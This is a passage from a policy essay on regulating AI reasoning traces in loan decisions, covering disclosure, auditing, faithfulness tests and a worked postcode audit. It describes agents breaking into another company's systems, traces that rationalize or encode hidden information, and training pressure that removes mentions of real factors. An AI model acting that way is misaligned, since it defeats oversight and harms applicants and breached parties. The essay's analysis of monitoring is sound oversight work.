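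A raw trace may run to thousands of words, and the CJEU has ruled that an explanation must be concise and intelligible. Developers also have reasons to keep traces from the public. Davies and Bearman mention that rivals can use them to train their own models, and that a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

A bank that buys its model may not have the reasoning trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Anthropic can return a model's raw reasoning to the business using it, while OpenAI returns only summaries. If banks had to show applicants the trace, a bank would have to use a supplier that provides the raw reasoning or pass on a summary it couldn't check.

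Even with the full trace, the applicant, like CK, sees only her own case and can't test what she reads.

### Showing traces to an auditor

An auditor can read thousands of traces, search them with software and keep trade secrets confidential. The best argument for this duty is that traces, even incomplete ones, can be enough to catch misconduct by AI agents, such as a break-in. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its trace monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) opens with the same incident and argues that developers shouldn't gain capability at the expense of scrutability.

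Access to the traces also lets auditors check what developers report about readability or faithfulness, since nobody can repeat those measurements without the traces. The main burdens are security and skilled labour. An auditor who spent two minutes on each of 10,000 traces would need about 333 hours, so software would have to do most of the reading.

For lending decisions, the duty is easier to satisfy without revealing anything. The company could open its archive, and the auditor could find thousands of sensible remarks about card balances and end the audit there. A company could also show the auditor a version of its system that differs from the one it uses on customers. Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose important differences between the monitoring set-up they tested and the one in daily use. A promise of access to traces "if available" requires nothing of the company when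 the model doesn't write any.

### Proving that traces are faithful

This is the only one of the four duties aimed directly at the real cause. Davies and Bearman describe three ways a trace can be unfaithful, each requiring a different test. A model may settle on an answer and then write reasons for it, which hint tests can reveal. It may need to write *something* to calculate, although the words don't describe the calculation. Researchers look for this by altering the trace and checking whether the model does worse. Or the model may encode information in its exact wording that no reader would notice. If so, paraphrasing the trace should hurt the model's performance.

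They would have developers publish scores on tests that cover all three failures, in several subject areas, before and after the later stages of training. No leading developer does this yet. It would require money and expert time, and developers would have to repeat it for each new model.

The scores also wouldn't prove that a model's stated reasons are its real ones. A developer could report excellent results on exam questions with planted hints, then sell the model to a bank that uses it on loan applications, where those results might not hold. Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, partly to make it harder for developers to tune their models to a known benchmark. But this also lets a developer pick a test on which its model does well, much as a lender can pick its reference applicant. Davies and Bearman expect the use of five indicators to give some protection, since a company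 that gamed one and neglected the rest would have an odd-looking set of scores.

A narrower requirement could give lawmakers more useful information. A lender could report the mention rate for a few named factors, such as race, sex and postcode, measured on its own applications, and attach the kind of licensing statement that Li and colleagues propose. An auditor could reproduce these figures, though they would cover only the listed factors.

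### The pressure to read well

Suppose two lenders use models that penalize the same postcode, and the penalty is mentioned in half of one model's traces but in none of the other's. A regulator who relies on reading traces will fine only the first lender. That lender will then change its supplier or rewrite its model's instructions until the complaints stop. Either step can remove the mentions without removing the penalty, even if neither lender tells its model to hide anything.

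Developers face the same pressure when they train models. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarizes research showing that training on how a trace looks can make it less informative about what the model is doing. A law could forbid such training, but Davies and Bearman think outsiders often couldn't verify what pressure a developer had put on its traces, and developers closely guard the details of their training.

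Measuring readability, for example, could backfire. Davies and Bearman propose scoring traces from 0 for unintelligible to 4 for easy to follow. The score has a sound purpose, because nobody can monitor gibberish. But if sales depended on it, the easiest way to raise it might be to tidy the traces, which would make them no more likely to mention the postcode.

Such training doesn't have to do harm. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor to judge how the trace reads. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose traces had become harder to monitor. This is encouraging for catching unsafe answers, but it may not help the loan applicant, because a trace that focuses on card balances and ends in a refusal could be highly informative about the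 output while leaving out the postcode.

Removing the pressure to hide reasoning isn't enough to make traces accurate either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* used school mathematics, with no monitor and nothing for the model to hide, yet correct answers still often came with invalid traces, especially on harder problems.

Regulators can at least avoid making things worse by basing penalties on a lender's decisions and counting an honest trace in its favour, so that the lender has less to gain from a trace that omits the real reasons.

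### A private record and a public explanation

One way to relieve the pressure is to keep the model's trace as a private working record and have the lender send the applicant a separate, short explanation written for her. OpenAI already does something close to this by keeping the raw trace private and showing a summary. Courts work in much the same way, since a judge can work through her reasoning in notes that nobody else expects to read.

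The case for keeping the record separate from the public explanation is that people write most candidly when they don't expect an audience, and companies have less reason to polish text that customers never see. Separation also lets companies keep the public explanation brief without shortening the record.

The applicant could receive a rationalization while the real reasons stay in a confidential record. An independent auditor would have to compare the two and ask why any factor in the record is missing from the letter. The auditor would probably find many omissions, since the models in Young's study mentioned hints far more often in their traces than in their final answers. But the record would then have an audience again, and later models trained on audited traces could learn what auditors look for. Lawmakers could prevent this by banning such training, much as the European Code bars developers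 from training on the inputs or outputs of an independent evaluator's tests without permission.

Separation therefore seems better than publishing every trace, as long as an outsider can compare the record with the letter. That comparison can't reveal a factor that both leave out.

### Checking decisions instead of reasons

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A reasoning trace is only one kind of evidence, and regulators could rely on other kinds.

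*Matched-input testing* is the intervention test applied to software. The auditor doesn't have to trust anyone's account of the reasons, and she can run thousands of pairs of inputs through a model in an afternoon. The main weakness is that she must first think of a factor to test, or have a program suggest one.

An *outcome audit* compares how real groups of applicants fared. If a lender refuses 30 per cent of applicants from one group and 20 per cent of similar applicants from another, the auditor has found a disadvantage without needing the model or knowing which facts in the file produced it. But the figures can't show why the gap exists, because the groups may differ in some lawful respect that the data don't record. Since July, an unexplained gap has not been enough to win a claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

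*Human review on the merits* gives the applicant a fresh decision from someone who applies the lender's criteria to her file. She can argue her case to a person, and the cause of the first refusal may stop mattering to her. Several American states made a similar choice when they stopped asking judges to determine a lawyer's motive for striking a juror. Reviewers should decide before reading the model's trace, because a fluent argument for refusal is likely to sway them. Even then, a reviewer could honestly uphold a refusal like the bank officer's, because the lending policy permits either decision.

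Of the three methods, human review does the most for an individual who has been treated badly, but only if she asks for it. An outcome audit is the best way to detect a problem across a whole portfolio, and a matched-input test can then show whether a suspected factor is causing it.

### A postcode and 1,000 pairs

Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on personal loans, and nearly all its refusal traces cite high card balances. An auditor takes 1,000 real applications from one district and copies each one, changing only the postcode. The decision changes in 60 pairs, always from a refusal at the real postcode to an approval at the other, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Of those 60 refusal traces, 12 mention the postcode.

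Suppose also that the model refused 400 of the original applications in total, and that 34 of the other 340 refusal traces mention the postcode too.

| | Postcode decided the refusal | Refused at either postcode | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the postcode | 12 | 34 | 46 |
| Trace does not mention it | 48 | 306 | 354 |
| Total | 60 | 340 | 400 |

If the auditor only reads the traces, she learns the figures in the right-hand column. The postcode appears in 46 of the 400 refusals, and card balances appear in nearly all 400. If she checks the balances against the files, she will find them correct. She would probably conclude that the lender turns down people with heavy card debts and occasionally mentions where they live. She couldn't tell which of the 46 refusals depended on the postcode, and she would have no reason to look more closely at the other 354.

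If she only runs the test, she learns that the postcode decided 60 of the 400 refusals, or 15 per cent (bottom row). Because she used real applications, she can name the 60 people, and the lender can reopen their cases. But she doesn't know whether the problem appeared in the traces, how the model used the postcode, or whether anyone at the lender had noticed.

With both, she can fill in the rest of the table and calculate the mention rate:

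mention rate = 12 / 60 = 20 per cent

Four out of five people who lost a loan because of their postcode would have found nothing about it in their traces. Before the auditor reads a trace, the chance that the postcode decided the refusal is 15 per cent. If the trace mentions the postcode, the chance rises to 12 in 46, or 26 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 48 in 354, or just under 14 per cent, so a trace that leaves out the postcode gives her almost no reassurance.

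Everything in the 48 incomplete traces may be accurate, as in the bank officer's letter. But if the lender copied its adverse action notices from those traces, each notice would omit a factor that decided the case, and the lender would probably breach its duty to give the principal reasons.

The 12 traces that do mention the postcode still help the lender fix the problem. If several of them refer to past defaults in the district, the lender knows roughly what the model has learned. The lender can delete the postcode from the applications and ask the auditor to run the test again. This time the auditor should also vary the applicant's bank branch and landlord's address, since the model could infer the district from either.
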